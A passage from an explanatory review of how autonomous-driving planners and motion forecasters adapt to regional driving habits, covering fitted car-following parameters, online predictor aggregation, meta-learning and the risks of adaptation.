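The researchers first fitted the settings to recordings from each city in nuPlan. They tried many combinations and kept the one whose simulated cars stayed closest to the recorded ones. The fitted target speed was 10 m/s in every city. The last column of the table applies the formula at 5 m/s (18 km/h).

| City | Minimum gap | Headway time | Maximum acceleration | Maximum braking | Desired gap at 5 m/s |
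|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 m | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 4.5 m |
| Boston | 1.0 m | 1.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 8.5 m |
| Singapore | 2.5 m | 1.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 10.0 m |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 m | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 3.5 m |

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that Boston drivers tailgate more than Pittsburgh drivers, because the recordings show smaller gaps in Boston. The fitted settings give Boston's simulated drivers the smaller gap only at speeds below 1 m/s. Above that speed, their longer headway time gives them the larger gap. The Las Vegas braking figure is also too low to take literally, since a driver braking that gently from 10 m/s would need 100 m to stop. The five settings jointly reproduce the recorded motion, so no single one reliably measures how people drive.

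While driving, AdaptiveDriver picks one of 16 typical combinations of settings. It then simulates several possible plans, with the other cars reacting according to those settings, and follows the best one. On a standard nuPlan test, it scored 93.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 for a similar planner that assumes other cars keep a constant speed. On a harder set of scenes, AdaptiveDriver scored 78.9 and the other planner scored 75.2.

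It also did well in unfamiliar cities. Leaving a city out of training lowered the score there by only 0.04 to 0.40 points compared with training on all four cities. Pittsburgh had the largest drop.

These small losses don't show that drivers in the four cities behave alike, because all reactive cars in nuPlan's simulator follow the IDM with the same fixed settings. A simulated driver in Singapore therefore responds just like one in Boston. When the other cars instead replayed their recorded paths, the loss was 0.06 to 0.79 points, but those cars can't react to the planner.

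Better estimates of the settings would add little in this simulator. Replacing AdaptiveDriver's estimates with the best-fitting settings for each recording raised the score by only 0.12 points. The IDM also covers only how drivers follow the car ahead, so it can't represent lane changes or merging, where local expectations about who gives way may matter more.

### Forecasters that keep learning

A system that predicts how road users will move can check each prediction moments later. *Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (Tong, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses these checks to combine models trained in Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas. Each model starts with a weight, and the system shifts weight toward the models that gave a higher probability to what happened. For example, two models might start with equal weights, with one giving a 60% probability to what a car does next and the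 other giving 20%. A simple update would change their weights to 75% and 25%. The paper's method also accounts for how consistently each model has done better or worse than the weighted mix, and it settled on the best model about 25 times faster than a standard method.

In Pittsburgh, where none of the three forecasters had been trained, the mix did better than any single one and came close to a forecaster trained there. It ended up relying mainly on the Boston forecaster. When the researchers changed the city three times without giving the system any signal, it adjusted the weights each time.

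This result seems to conflict with the planner study, in which even a perfect choice among experts helped little. But the experts in Japan may all have been unsuited to the new roads, and the method can't supply knowledge that all its forecasters lack. Tong and colleagues had a similar problem with data from another company, Lyft, on which the forecasters trained on the three cities did badly. A version of the mix that also included a forecaster with handwritten rules soon came to rely on those rules.

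Other methods change the forecaster itself or its inputs. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes some forecasters that adjust a few of their weights after each error, some that are trained in advance to learn quickly from new examples, and some that keep recent examples in memory.

Meta-learning trains a model in advance to learn quickly. *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning* (Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone, 2022) gives an existing forecaster an extra layer that adapts by Bayesian regression before deployment, during driving or both. The regression starts from what the model learned elsewhere and adjusts as local evidence builds up, so a few unusual drivers can't change the forecaster much. Suppose drivers keep 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead in the source city and 1 second in the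 new one. If the model gives its starting estimate the weight of 10 observations, the estimate is 1.25 seconds after 10 local observations and 1.05 after 90.

The pedestrian forecaster in *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (2025) adapts to a new place without changing any weights. It receives the current scene and recorded paths from the same place that resemble the one it is predicting. The researchers trained it only on synthetic data, so these examples are its only information about how people walk at a real location.

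Few tests change the traffic norms as well as the roads. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* reports one, in which a simulated pedestrian was moved to a new map. Without further training, it crossed successfully about as often as before but less safely, and a relatively small amount of extra training recovered part of the lost safety. Extra training under different traffic norms led to qualitatively different behavior. Because the norms were simulated, the test doesn't show how much data a model would need to learn how people behave in a real city.

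The amount of local data needed also depends on how often the behavior occurs. A car can record following distances every second, but it may drive for a long time before it records a pedestrian stepping into a four-second gap in traffic. If drivers decide independently and the yielding rate is near 50%, about 400 encounters are usually enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points. Separate estimates for ten types of crossing would require about 4,000 encounters.

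### Country, city or individual?

Some differences, such as the side of the road people drive on, apply to everyone in a jurisdiction. Such rules can differ between cities in the same country. For example, drivers may turn right on red in San Francisco but generally not in New York City. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends small regional adapters that developers could update quickly for a new city. These adapters suit rules and signs, which a car can't safely learn by trial and error.

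Habits vary more within a city than between cities. AdaptiveDriver did slightly better with 16 behavior types that were not tied to any city than with one set of settings per city (93.5 against 93.3 on the standard test, and 78.9 against 78.0 on the harder one). Grouping crossings by type also improved the path forecasts for Germany and Japan more than a country label did.

A vehicle can start from the local average and revise its prediction as it watches a particular person. Drivers yielded in about 15% of the encounters in Doha and 48% of those in Ankara. Suppose that in both cities, 80% of drivers who are going to yield slow down early, and so do 10% of those who aren't. If a driver slows early, the chance of yielding rises to 59% in Doha and 88% in Ankara. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 92% and 98%. Local data therefore matters most early in an encounter,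 before the other person has done anything that indicates what they will do.

### The risks of adapting

Group averages can turn into stereotypes. A model that predicted everyone in Nagoya would obey red lights would be right most of the time, but it would fail to warn the vehicle about the few people who disobey them, whom the vehicle most needs to avoid. Well-calibrated probabilities reduce this risk.

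A model that forecasts driver behavior has to account for bad local habits, but a driving policy shouldn't copy them. Lu and colleagues note that driving culture sometimes goes against traffic regulations, yet their model imitates local drivers and directly outputs the acceleration for a vehicle to use. A policy that imitated Japanese drivers in 2016 would have failed to stop at most crosswalks where someone was waiting. One that imitated drivers in Trabzon might learn to stop more often for men in formal clothes than for men in casual clothes.

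Ignoring local habits completely is also unsafe. Where few drivers stop at crosswalks, a driver following an automated vehicle may not expect it to brake. The vehicle should still stop, but it can slow earlier and more gently if its forecaster predicts the driver behind will be surprised.

Adaptation can also make a model worse in the places where it was first trained. When Li, Javanmardi and colleagues fine-tuned their planner on the 20 new scenes without protecting what it had already learned, its lateral offset at the four original sites rose by a total of 17 to 38 m, roughly 4 to 9 m per site. Mixing in 200 scenes from those sites, which requires the developer to keep some of the old data, limited the total increase to 0.9 m. Fang and colleagues' test-time adaptation avoids the problem by resetting after every scene.
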